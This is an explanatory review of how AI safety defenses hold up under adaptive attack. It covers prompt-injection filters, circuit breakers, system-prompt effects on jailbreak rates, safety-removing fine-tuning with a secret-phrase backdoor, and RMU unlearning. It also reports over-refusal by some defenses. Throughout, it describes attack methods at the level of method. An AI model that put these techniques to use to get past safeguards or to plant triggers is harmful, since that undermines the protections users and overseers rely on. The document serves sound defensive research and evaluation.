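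Three other defenses retrain the model using examples of attacks. The one in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is designed to stop jailbreaks, while StruQ and Meta SecAlign deal with prompt injection. Four more (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are filters, separate programs that check a model's input or output text.

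Data Sentinel and MELON both depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction to take that action probably came from the material it was reading.

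The study considers white-box attackers, black-box attackers who see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, and black-box attackers who see only the finished text. At all three levels of access, Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a great deal of computing power. They wanted to know whether anyone could break each defense, not how hard that would be. In their view, a defense that a cluster of processors can beat in a day is not secure.

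Their attacks belong to four families, which all propose a prompt, score the result, keep what works and try again. Gradient methods use the target model's internal calculations to choose tokens. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model by rewarding prompts that come closer to success, and the team also gave this model the methods section of the paper that had proposed the defense. Search methods keep a pool of promising prompts and have a language model rewrite them. In the fourth family, people write the prompts.

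The team tested most of the prompt-injection defenses on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent uses tools such as email while an attacker plants instructions in what the agent reads. They tested jailbreak defenses on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The table compares the results of the adaptive attacks with those of a static AgentDojo attack or with the result in the defense's original paper. Ranges cover four base models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Meta SecAlign.

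| Defense | Success in static or original test | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 0–28% | 47–99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0–25% | 69–100% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.8% | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | 0–31% | 81–94% |
| PromptGuard | 0–35% | 75–99% |
| PIGuard | 0–1% | 49–71% |
| Model Armor | 0–33% | 56–90% |
| Data Sentinel | Almost no missed attacks | Bypassed in every case |
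| MELON | 0–23% | 71–95% |

A gradient attack on RPO succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests, and a reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 98%. An attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested.

Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on one base model, Meta SecAlign, whose developers had already trained it against prompt injection. Without Spotlighting, the static attack worked on that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it worked 30% of the time without Spotlighting and 28% with it. GPT-5 Mini resisted the static attack every time even without a defense, so a team that tested only on that model could have reported a perfect score for a defense that did nothing.

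The adaptive attack is a better test of what a defense adds, because it usually beats the undefended model. It succeeded in every scenario against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 99% of scenarios with Spotlighting. GPT-5 Mini is an exception to the "above 95%" summary, since adding Spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses add no robustness, which seems too strong for that model. But they report that their search varies a lot from run to run, and they ran it only once per scenario, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

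PIGuard resisted attacks best of the defenses tested on AgentDojo, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks so much harmless material will also stop some attacks, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would still resist attacks if someone tuned it to an acceptable rate of false alarms. PromptGuard let the same model complete 72% of ordinary tasks but stopped only 6% of the adaptive attacks on it.

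### What the attackers needed

The static AgentDojo attack uses one fixed template, whereas the search could send up to 800 queries per scenario, so some of the increase between the table's two columns comes from extra tries. Successful searches usually needed far fewer than 800 queries, though. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, the median was 14, compared with 13 without a defense. PIGuard raised the median to 46, and the highest median for any combination was 110. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, but they show that most of the prompt-injection results did not depend on the very large budget the study assumes.

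A more serious qualification is that the attacks used information a real attacker might not have. When the team attacked the filters, the search received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a real service might not reveal. The reinforcement-learning attacks on RPO and circuit breakers used the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words. Anyone running an open-weight model can read these, but a customer of a commercial chatbot may see only text.

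The tests of MELON measured how much knowing the defense helps an attacker. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any knowledge of MELON, because it sometimes found, by chance, prompts that affected only the real run. Success rose to 95% after the team gave the attacking model full details of the method, so secrecy offered some protection but did not stop most of the attacks.

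Nasr and colleagues also chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defense. This is reasonable for finding out whether a defense can fail, but it makes the results unsuitable for ranking the 12 defenses, which they warn against. They skipped defenses in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because those defenses would have blocked their attacks by design in most scenarios. The results therefore apply to defenses that rely on a model or filter to recognize an attack.

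Like the 2020 re-test of image defenses, whose novelty NeurIPS reviewers had doubted, the paper by Nasr and colleagues presented no fundamentally new attack. It went to a security conference, USENIX Security 2026.

### A contest for human attackers

Nasr and colleagues ran the human tests as an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and at least one of them beat each challenge. Participants typed text for the agent to read, watched what the agent did, and tried again. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense. Shorter successful prompts earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep going after their first success.

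The organizers compared people with the automated search on the 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors people, because hundreds of them could work on a scenario that the search tried only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

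Success rates per submission were much lower, and by this measure some defenses look more useful. In the challenge with MELON and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons before acting, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defense and 0.4% with it. MELON still counts as broken because participants produced 69 successful injections against it overall. But a reduction that large would help a service that noticed repeated attempts and blocked the sender. An attack success rate based on whether anyone ever succeeds doesn't measure that benefit.

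However, the per-submission rates are too unreliable to show which defenses help. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, though Spotlighting is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Each defense faced only one scenario in the contest, and Nasr and colleagues caution that participants varied greatly in skill and effort and that some may have sent the same text repeatedly.

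### How circuit breakers work

Circuit breakers are the best example for following one defense through several re-tests. Zou and colleagues tested their method against more kinds of attack than most papers cover, including white-box attacks, and other researchers began checking it within days of the code's release.

Ordinary safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, but if a jailbreak gets past the refusal, the model is as capable of harm as before. Zou and colleagues instead tried to disrupt the representations (the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token) that arise while the model is writing something harmful. They argued that these representations are much the same whichever attack produced them, so a defender would not have to predict every attack.

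The training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other receives a small set of adjustable weights. It also uses two collections of text, a harmful set $x_s$ and a set of ordinary conversations and proper refusals $x_r$. If $r$ is a representation in the frozen copy and $r_{cb}$ is the corresponding one in the copy under training, the training minimizes

$$c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(r(x_s),\,r_{cb}(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\lVert r(x_r)-r_{cb}(x_r)\rVert_2$$

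The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term turns the harmful representations away from their original direction, and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, stops this once they reach a right angle. The second term keeps the representations of ordinary text close to the originals. The weight $c_s$ starts at its maximum and falls by half during training, while $c_r$ rises from zero until the two are equal. If the method works, a model that begins a harmful reply soon starts producing nonsense.

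If a model already refuses harmful requests, a training example that includes the request would trigger a refusal, and the harmful representations would never appear. Zou and colleagues therefore deleted the requests from some of the training examples and kept only the harmful replies.

### What the paper tested and left out

Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on HarmBench requests under ten conditions, one with no attack and nine with different attacks. Some attacks used prompts written by people or by another language model. GCG added its optimized string to the request, and a prefilling attack wrote the start of the model's reply. Two other attacks directly altered the numbers inside the model. Circuit breakers reduced the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B, which is similar in size.

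These results covered a wide range of attackers, but nearly all the attacks were general-purpose. The team had also chosen the method's settings using static attacks from HarmBench. Nobody had designed an attack around how circuit breakers work. The paper did not list this as a limitation, and its abstract described protection "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks".

In their closing section, Zou and colleagues did acknowledge another limit, their focus on single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message. The abstract and introduction do not mention this. In the checklist that NeurIPS requires, they answered in the published version that the abstract and introduction accurately reflected the paper's scope. They also answered that they had not provided error bars, and pointed instead to the number and diversity of their attacks.

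The NeurIPS page for Zou and colleagues' paper links to its OpenReview record. This account is based on the published paper and the public re-tests, not on the reviews.

### The first public re-tests

The research group Confirm Labs posted *Breaking Circuit Breakers* a few days after Gray Swan, the company where most of the method's developers worked, released the method's code and models. The post noted that all the attacks in the original paper relied on what it called token forcing, which means searching for a prompt that makes the model likely to begin with a particular phrase, such as "Sure, here are instructions". It reported that the defended model was moderately vulnerable when the attacker aimed for a different opening, and highly vulnerable to a new white-box attack guided by the model's internal activity.

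Some readers thought the evidence for the moderate vulnerability was thin. In the discussion under *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one objected that the team had chosen the opening phrase using a single harmful request and then tested it on that same request. The reply was that a working phrase had been easy to find, on the fourth try. The objector cared more about how much work the defense created for an attacker, and would have considered it a very strong result if GCG needed four times as many runs per success. The two sides were using different threat models. A single success refutes the claim that a defense is unbreakable, but it gives little evidence of how much work a typical attacker would have to do.

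The post also found that circuit breakers made the model refuse harmless requests far more often. On OR-Bench, which contains harmless prompts that sound suspicious, refusals rose from 4% to 38.5%. Zou and colleagues had found a rise from 2.2% to 6.2% on WildChat, which contains ordinary conversations with chatbots. Both measurements can be right, since few ordinary users write prompts like those in OR-Bench. But a model that refuses more readily will do better on any test of harmful requests, so part of the improvement in robustness may come from a lower threshold for refusing.

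Another public critic had predicted that probes, a simpler method, would do just as well. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's representations and stops the reply if they look harmful, without changing the model. Zou and colleagues then added a comparison with probes to the main body of their paper. Across five of the test conditions on Llama-3, attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against a simple probe, 6.8% against a more complex one and 3.1% against circuit breakers. As Zou and colleagues acknowledge, the attackers did not know about the probes or try to evade them, so fully adaptive attacks might have succeeded against the probes more often.

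After a day of experiments with the released code, the critic conceded that this prediction was wrong, as was the prediction that attack text would work much better before a harmful request than after it. In the critic's tests, attacks on the embeddings seemed to succeed about half the time, far more often than the paper reported. The critic later traced the difference to trusting an automated judge, whereas Zou and colleagues had checked its results by hand. The exchange took place on a public forum and led to improvements in the paper.

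### Stronger attacks within the paper's scope

The attack on embeddings led to the most complete early failure. Instead of writing text, the attacker sets the model's input numbers directly, often to values that no text could produce. Zou and colleagues reported success rates of 9.6% on Llama-3 and 15.7% on Mistral. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the attack and reached 100%.

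This attack requires the model's weights, and Zou and colleagues had called it "an unrealistically strong threat model" in their results table. Someone with the weights could more easily fine-tune the safeguard away. Schwinn also acknowledged that the finding might not apply to more realistic attackers. But Zou and colleagues had used their embedding results to represent worst-case attackers, so the re-test fell within the scope they had claimed. As with the image defenses, they had tested a weak version of the strong attacker they named.

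Optimized strings of real tokens were much less successful. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) trained a language model to generate many such strings quickly. None broke circuit breakers on an initial set of 100 harmful requests. On a larger set of 520, they succeeded on 10, or about 2%. The researchers had applied circuit breakers to Llama-2 themselves rather than testing the original team's model, but the result agrees with the low rate Zou and colleagues reported for GCG.

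Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, showed that low rates like these depend partly on what the attack optimizes for. The standard version of GCG looks for the prompt $x$ that maximizes

$$P(\text{a fixed opening such as "Sure, here is"}\mid x)$$

A model can begin with that phrase and then say nothing harmful, in which case the attack has achieved its objective and still failed. Geisler and colleagues replaced the objective with

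$$P(\text{harmful reply}\mid x)$$

To estimate this, their attack collects several replies from the model, has a judge score each for harmfulness, and favors prompts that make the more harmful replies more likely. This adapts the attack to what that model tends to say. The idea builds on the 2020 re-test of image defenses, where several attacks had optimized the wrong objective.

According to the paper's abstract, the new objective raised the attack success rate against circuit breakers from 2% to 50%, but these two figures cover different requests. On all 200 HarmBench requests in the test, the rate rose from 2% to 23%. The 50% covers only requests on which an attack had already broken the undefended model, and for these the attack on circuit breakers started from the undefended model's harmful reply. Those requests were probably easier, so the 23% should be compared with the original 2%.

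Even 23% is a large increase, and it came from changing only GCG's objective. Geisler and colleagues ran each attack once, scored only the model's most likely reply, and had too little computing time to explore further. The new objective also raised success on the undefended model, from 35% to 73%. Circuit breakers still blocked most of these attacks, but far fewer than the original test suggested.

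Nasr and colleagues later removed most of the remaining protection, reaching a 100% success rate on HarmBench. Their attacking model wrote prompts in ordinary language and learned from each reply, whereas Geisler and colleagues had kept GCG's limit of a 20-token string. The comparison isn't exact, because Nasr and colleagues counted the best of five tries in each session. But both attacks used individual prompts with harmful requests, the setting Zou and colleagues said they covered, so both count against the paper's claim of protection from unseen attacks.

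### Attacks spread over a conversation

The paper's one stated limit, single-turn conversations, also mattered. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used an automated form of Crescendo, an attack that gradually leads a conversation toward a harmful request. The attacking model had up to ten turns and could backtrack ten times. The attack succeeded in 54.2% of attempts against the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3, only slightly less often than against the original model.

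Other multi-turn attacks had less success. *D-Judge* (2026) tested five of them on HarmBench requests and found that circuit breakers reduced the average success rate from 45.6% to 17.0%, a drop of about 63%, compared with the 90% drop Zou and colleagues reported for their ten single-turn conditions. Success rates for individual attacks in *D-Judge* ranged from 12.9% to 23.4%, well below the 54.2% for Crescendo in the earlier paper. Different requests, judges or limits on tries could explain the gap. Both papers found success rates substantially above the original average of 3.8%, so circuit breakers offer some protection in longer conversations, but less than the single-turn tests suggest.

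This attacker is much more realistic than one who edits embeddings, because anyone with access to a chatbot can send a second message. Zou and colleagues did limit their claim to single messages, so the multi-turn results do not refute it. But they stated the limit in half a sentence near the end, and someone who read only the abstract would reasonably have assumed that the defense covered ordinary conversations.

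By 2026, some researchers assumed from the start that attackers could adapt. *D-Judge* defends against attackers who use an automated judge to score each reply and decide what to try next. To disrupt that scoring, it rewrites the model's replies without changing their meaning. It reduced the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks to 10.7% on its own and to 3.0% when combined with circuit breakers. The main threat to this defense is an attacker who knows that the replies have been rewritten and changes the judge accordingly.

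*Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark for AI agents by Jain, Hartmann and Li, uses an attacking model that sees how the defended model has responded and changes its approach from round to round, across 21 scenarios. The attacker's first message alone succeeded between 0% and 1% of the time, so every model tested would have looked almost perfectly safe on a benchmark that stopped there.

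## System prompts and other settings held fixed in tests

In most jailbreak tests, attackers can write any message they like but can't change the system prompt that comes before it. Researchers usually choose one system prompt for each model and use it throughout the paper. They also fix the sampling settings, the maximum reply length and the judge that scores the replies. Each of these choices affects the results, but researchers often don't say which attackers it rules out.

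### Who controls the system prompt

In a company's chat product, the company writes the system prompt and users can only add messages after it. Developers who use a model through an API usually write their own system prompt. An attacker there might be the developer, who can change the prompt, or one of the developer's customers, who can't. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can rewrite or delete the system prompt, along with any defense that consists only of added instructions.

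Testing a model with a single system prompt means assuming that the attacker can't change the prompt and that it fairly represents the ones people will use. The first assumption is reasonable for a chat product but wrong for a downloaded model. The second is doubtful in almost every case, since a bank and a language school that build on the same model will give it different instructions.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues made the problem well known at ICLR 2024 with *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. They tested 11 open-weight models from the Llama 2, Vicuna, Falcon and MPT families. They left out the system prompt and varied sampling settings, such as the temperature and the number of likely tokens the model could choose from, rather than searching for clever wording. For each request, they generated replies under many settings and kept the most harmful one.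 The rate of harmful replies rose from 0% to more than 95%, and the attack used about a thirtieth of the computation of the best attacks of the time.

That figure comes from omitting the system prompt, using unusual sampling settings and trying repeatedly, so it doesn't show how much the prompt alone mattered. But anyone who downloads a model can do all three, and safety tests run only at the default settings had missed the problem.

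Removing the system prompt doesn't always help the attacker. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran the GCG attack on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of them with a system prompt, depending on other details of the setup, and on 47% without one. A paper therefore can't rely on one test without a system prompt to cover every other system prompt.

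### What the benchmarks fixed

Before 2024, nearly every paper on automated jailbreaks used its own test. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine different setups and built a shared one. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most probable next token. They also fixed the length of replies at 512 tokens, because length alone could change success rates by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges that earlier papers used.

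Mazeika and colleagues class system prompts as a defense built into the model, like safety training. They group attackers by how much access they have to the model, from none to white-box. An attacker who rewrites the system prompt has no obvious place in this scheme.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) states in its limitations section that attackers may not modify the system prompt or prefill the start of the reply. The benchmark also uses greedy decoding, with replies of 150 tokens by default.

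Its two open-weight models get very different system prompts. Llama-2's long prompt forbids harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Vicuna's calls only for helpful, detailed and polite answers. Comparing the two models therefore partly means comparing their prompts. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the benchmark's harmless requests and Vicuna refused 9%, a gap the prompts may partly explain.

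Papers reuse these prompts from earlier papers. *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) reports that different system prompts changed how well attacks and defenses worked, and cites this as its reason for using an earlier paper's prompts. The same finding could have been a reason to test several prompts. Researchers also disagree about what the default is. Beyer and colleagues ran one Llama-2 experiment with no system prompt, which they describe as the recommended setup, while JailbreakBench uses the model's long safety prompt.

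### An attacker who writes part of the prompt

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reached a 100% success rate on most leading models of the time. They kept the default system prompts because companies might later restrict access to them, and said they made an exception only for Anthropic's Claude models.

That exception changed the results for two Claude models. The team took an attack tuned on GPT-4 and tried it once per request. With the whole attack in the user's message, it succeeded on 2% of requests to Claude 2.0 and 86% of requests to Claude 3 Sonnet. With part of it in the system prompt, it succeeded on 90% of requests to Claude 2.0 and 70% to Claude 3 Sonnet. Which of the two looks safer therefore depends on whether the attacker is a chat user or a developer. The attack never succeeded on Claude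 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus either way.

A second attack, which combined the team's prompt with prefilling, had a 100% success rate on every Claude model tested, though the judge wrongly counted some of Claude 2.1's replies as harmful. JailbreakBench's rules would have excluded this attack too.

The paper's results for GPT-4o also depend on the system prompt, although its description of the setup mentions this only for Claude. The team's standard attack text failed on every request. A reworded version, split between the system prompt and the user's message, succeeded on 72% of requests, and on 100% after an automated search. Because the wording also changed, the system prompt may not account for the improvement. But the 100% rate applies to a developer, who can set the system prompt, and not to someone typing into a chat window. The paper's summary table lists only access to token probabilities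 as a requirement.

### Changing only the system prompt

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the system prompt in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They prepared attacks on seven open-weight models in their default state and reused the same attack text under five other system prompts. Each described a personality trait from a standard psychological model, and none mentioned safety. Without an attack, every model refused every harmful request under every prompt.

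Adding an attack changed the results a great deal. The table shows some of these results alongside the Claude results. The Llama figures are for the search attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues developed.

| Models compared | System prompt | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet | None | 2% and 86% |
| Claude 2.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet | Partly written by the attacker | 90% and 70% |
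| Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B | Default | 2% and 14% |
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B | Conscientious personality | 58% and 14% |
| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | Default | 88% and 90% |
| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | Extraverted personality | 80% and 38% |

No trait was safe or unsafe in general. The conscientious prompt raised this attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B by 56 points, but raised a second attack's by only 4 points and a third's not at all. The wording of a prompt also mattered. On Llama-2-13B, the original prompt for agreeableness reduced the success rate from 14% to 6%, while ten paraphrases of it averaged 18.4%. Park and colleagues also tested 15 role prompts from a public collection. Success rates ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor, compared with a default rate of 14%.

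In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality prompt raised the success rate. Some of these increases may be due to chance, because five personality prompts were compared with the default in each combination and a single request changed the rate by two percentage points. The jump from 2% to 58% is far too large to be chance, but the drop from 14% to 6% is a difference of only four requests.

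Park and colleagues propose scoring a model $m$ under an attack $a$ by how much the attack success rate (ASR) varies across system prompts $s$:

$$\mathrm{SSI}(m,a)=1-2\,\mathrm{Std}_{s}\big(\mathrm{ASR}(m,a,s)\big)$$

A score of 1 means the prompt makes no difference. Llama-3-8B scores 0.881 and Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.621, but every personality prompt made Llama-3.1-8B safer than its default did, so its lower score reflects improvement. If an attacker controls the prompt, a better measure is the highest attack success rate under any prompt, $\max_s \mathrm{ASR}(m,a,s)$. That rate is 88% for Llama-3-8B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. It is 58% for Llama-2-7B and 38% for Llama-2-13B, although Llama-2-7B has the lower rate under the default prompt.

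The 2% starting point for Llama-2-7B probably reflects a weaker version of the attack in the later study. Andriushchenko and colleagues had reached 100% on the same model with the same 50 requests, even with the long safety prompt in place. Their attack text alone succeeded on none of the requests, adding a random search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting the search from an earlier success raised it to 100%. If the later version was weaker, the system prompt matters most against attacks of middling strength, and a thorough search can overcome even a prompt written for safety.

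All seven models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current commercial systems. Park and colleagues also leave out tool use and long conversations, which are normal for AI agents.

### Templates, sampling, judges and small samples

Some settings change the result even though they are unrelated to what the attacker can do. Beyer and colleagues describe a space that Llama-2 normally produces at the start of each reply. When they left it out of the attack's target text, GCG's success rate fell from 91% to 63%, and someone reading the output would not see the error.

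They also object to greedy decoding, which most jailbreak papers use, because real chatbots choose words with some randomness. A model that refuses under greedy decoding may still give some users a harmful reply. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that changing the number and arrangement of tries reversed the ranking of two attacks.

The choice of judge can matter even more. In the same study, attacks that translate requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by a keyword check and 2.7% when scored by a language model with detailed instructions. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used language-model judges on more than five million replies. The measured attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models, so switching judges can change which model looks safer.

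Small samples add uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues find that many papers use 100 requests or fewer, as does their own comparison of setups. For a measured rate of 77 in 100, the interval is roughly 68% to 85%, which covers nearly all the variation they found among setups with a system prompt. Without a system prompt, the rate fell to 47%, well outside that interval.

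### When one prompt is enough

The main argument for a fixed prompt is that it makes results comparable across papers. Chao and colleagues point out that results can vary widely when the system prompt or sampling changes, and a common setup removes that source of variation. Beyer and colleagues also want more standardization, because when every team picks its own setup, later teams have to rerun all the earlier methods.

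This is a good argument for ranking attacks on one model under one prompt. It is weaker for ranking models, since the order can reverse under another prompt. A benchmark could keep results comparable by fixing a set of prompts instead of one and reporting the highest success rate along with the average.

Some providers control the system prompt, so it is fair for tests of their chat products to exclude an attacker who rewrites it. Those tests should then use the product's own prompt or something close to it. This argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, which make up 24 of the 33 models in HarmBench and all seven in the study by Park and colleagues.

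Holding the system prompt and other settings fixed is also harmless in most papers that propose attacks. As with small changes to images, an attack that works within these limits is also available to an attacker who has fewer restrictions. The limits matter more in papers on defenses, where a low attack success rate under one prompt gives only an upper limit on the model's safety. If the model is downloadable and the abstract calls it robust, results under untested prompts could overturn that conclusion.

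Testing more system prompts is practical if the attacks stay fixed. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) gave one small Google model 100 system prompts of the kinds businesses use and ran 2,622 attack prompts under each. That is about 262,000 queries, roughly what GCG needs to attack a single request. Rerunning a search like GCG for every system prompt would take far more queries, so most teams could run only static attacks.

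## Fine-tuning left out of tests of refusal and unlearning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and with them any safeguards that earlier training put there, whereas rewriting a system prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Developers built refusal training for models that people could use only by typing prompts, and researchers tested it with prompts. Those tests didn't cover the kinds of access people gained in 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on their own data.

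### Ten examples for under 20 cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how fine-tuning affects refusals. They assumed an attacker who chooses the training examples but must use the developer's standard training procedure. This covers both downloaded models and companies' fine-tuning services. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, then tested it on 330 other harmful requests based on uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the share of replies with the top score before and after fine-tuning.

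| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. The attack took only five weight updates on Llama 2, whereas the original safety training had used thousands or millions of examples. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The team used the same prompt before and after training, so the prompt doesn't explain the increases.

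A company that sells fine-tuning can screen the examples its customers upload. Qi and colleagues tested that defense with the obedience examples, which contained nothing harmful but trained the model to treat following instructions as its first priority. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of these examples, although GPT-4 had flagged all 100 of the openly harmful ones.

Alpaca and Dolly are datasets of everyday instructions and helpful answers that developers use to make models more useful. Training on them weakened refusals too, though much less. The model may partly forget its safety training, or learning to be more helpful may make it refuse less. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot for high school students could weaken its refusals without noticing, even with no attacker involved. A threat model that lists only malicious users would omit this risk.

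The remedies Qi and colleagues tried helped only in part. Mixing 100 examples of safe behavior into the 100 harmful ones reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning. Testing a model after fine-tuning can also miss harmful behavior. The team trained one version to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase, and it gave harmful replies to 4.2% of the plain test requests and 63.3% of those with the phrase.

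Lermen and Rogers-Smith (2024), in *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70b*, showed that fine-tuning also works on a model ten times the size, which afterwards refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two benchmarks. They argued that testing fine-tuning should be a core part of assessing the risks of releasing a model's weights. A policy brief from Stanford HAI (2024), a university research institute, noted that six major companies offered fine-tuning of their closed models or planned to, and that this brought the risks of those models closer to the risks of open ones.

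Qi and colleagues presented their results in a talk at ICLR 2024. By then, fine-tuning was a known and cheap attack, and readers could reasonably expect a paper on a new safeguard to state whether the safeguard covered it.

### Unlearning and how RMU works

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. Unlearning is training meant to remove that knowledge so that a jailbreak cannot extract it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, ICML 2024) presented a way to measure such knowledge and a method for removing it.

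The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote them to test knowledge close to what a weapons builder would need, and removed anything too sensitive to publish. The team applied its method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), to biology and cybersecurity.

Like circuit breakers, RMU trains one copy of the model and keeps another frozen. It uses a "forget set" of hazardous text and a "retain set" of ordinary text. For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers that the question writers had used, and the retain set came from Wikipedia. RMU picks a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ before training and keeps it fixed.

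When the training copy reads a token $t$ of hazardous text, one of its layers produces a list of numbers $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$. Training pushes those numbers toward a scaled-up version of the random direction, by minimizing the average over tokens of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2$$

The constant $c$ sets how large the numbers become. On ordinary text, training keeps the numbers close to those of the frozen copy:

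$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t)-M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2$$

The method minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the balance between forgetting and preserving. It changes weights in only three layers. On hazardous text, those layers output activations so large that later layers can't process them properly, and the model often writes gibberish.

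An earlier version of the paper instead described a method called CUT, which was meant to steer the model's activations on hazardous topics toward those of a novice. Further experiments showed that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, and that the novice direction made no difference. Li and colleagues therefore replaced that direction with a random one and got the same performance. This suggests that the method may make a model worse at a subject without making it more like a model that never learned it.

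RMU did very well by the benchmark's own measure. On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, it cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The three rival methods either left more hazardous knowledge or did much more damage to general knowledge. RMU was not very precise, though, since it also cut accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%.

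### Which attackers the WMDP paper covered

Li and colleagues assumed a company that keeps its weights private. Attackers can jailbreak the model through an API, where they see its text and next-token probabilities but not its internal activity. The threat model also allows them to fine-tune the model through the company's service, because the company can run the unlearning afterwards, just before it puts the customized model online. In that order, attackers never train a model that has already been through unlearning. Li and colleagues state that fine-tuning after unlearning "is not covered by our threat model".

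Although the team had excluded attackers who fine-tune the model, they tested this attack in an appendix. Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set restored its performance on the cybersecurity questions. The team concluded that RMU "does not mitigate risks from open-source models" and asked other researchers to work on the problem. Later that year, several members of the team helped develop TAR, a safeguard meant to withstand fine-tuning.

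The paper states this exclusion much more openly than most do, but it does not describe it consistently. The discussion section first says that unlearning reduces risk for both closed and open models, then limits the benefit for open models to people who use them as released and says that relearning remains unaddressed. The introduction presents unlearning as a tool for closed models, while the abstract mentions no such limit. The team applied unlearning only to open-weight models.

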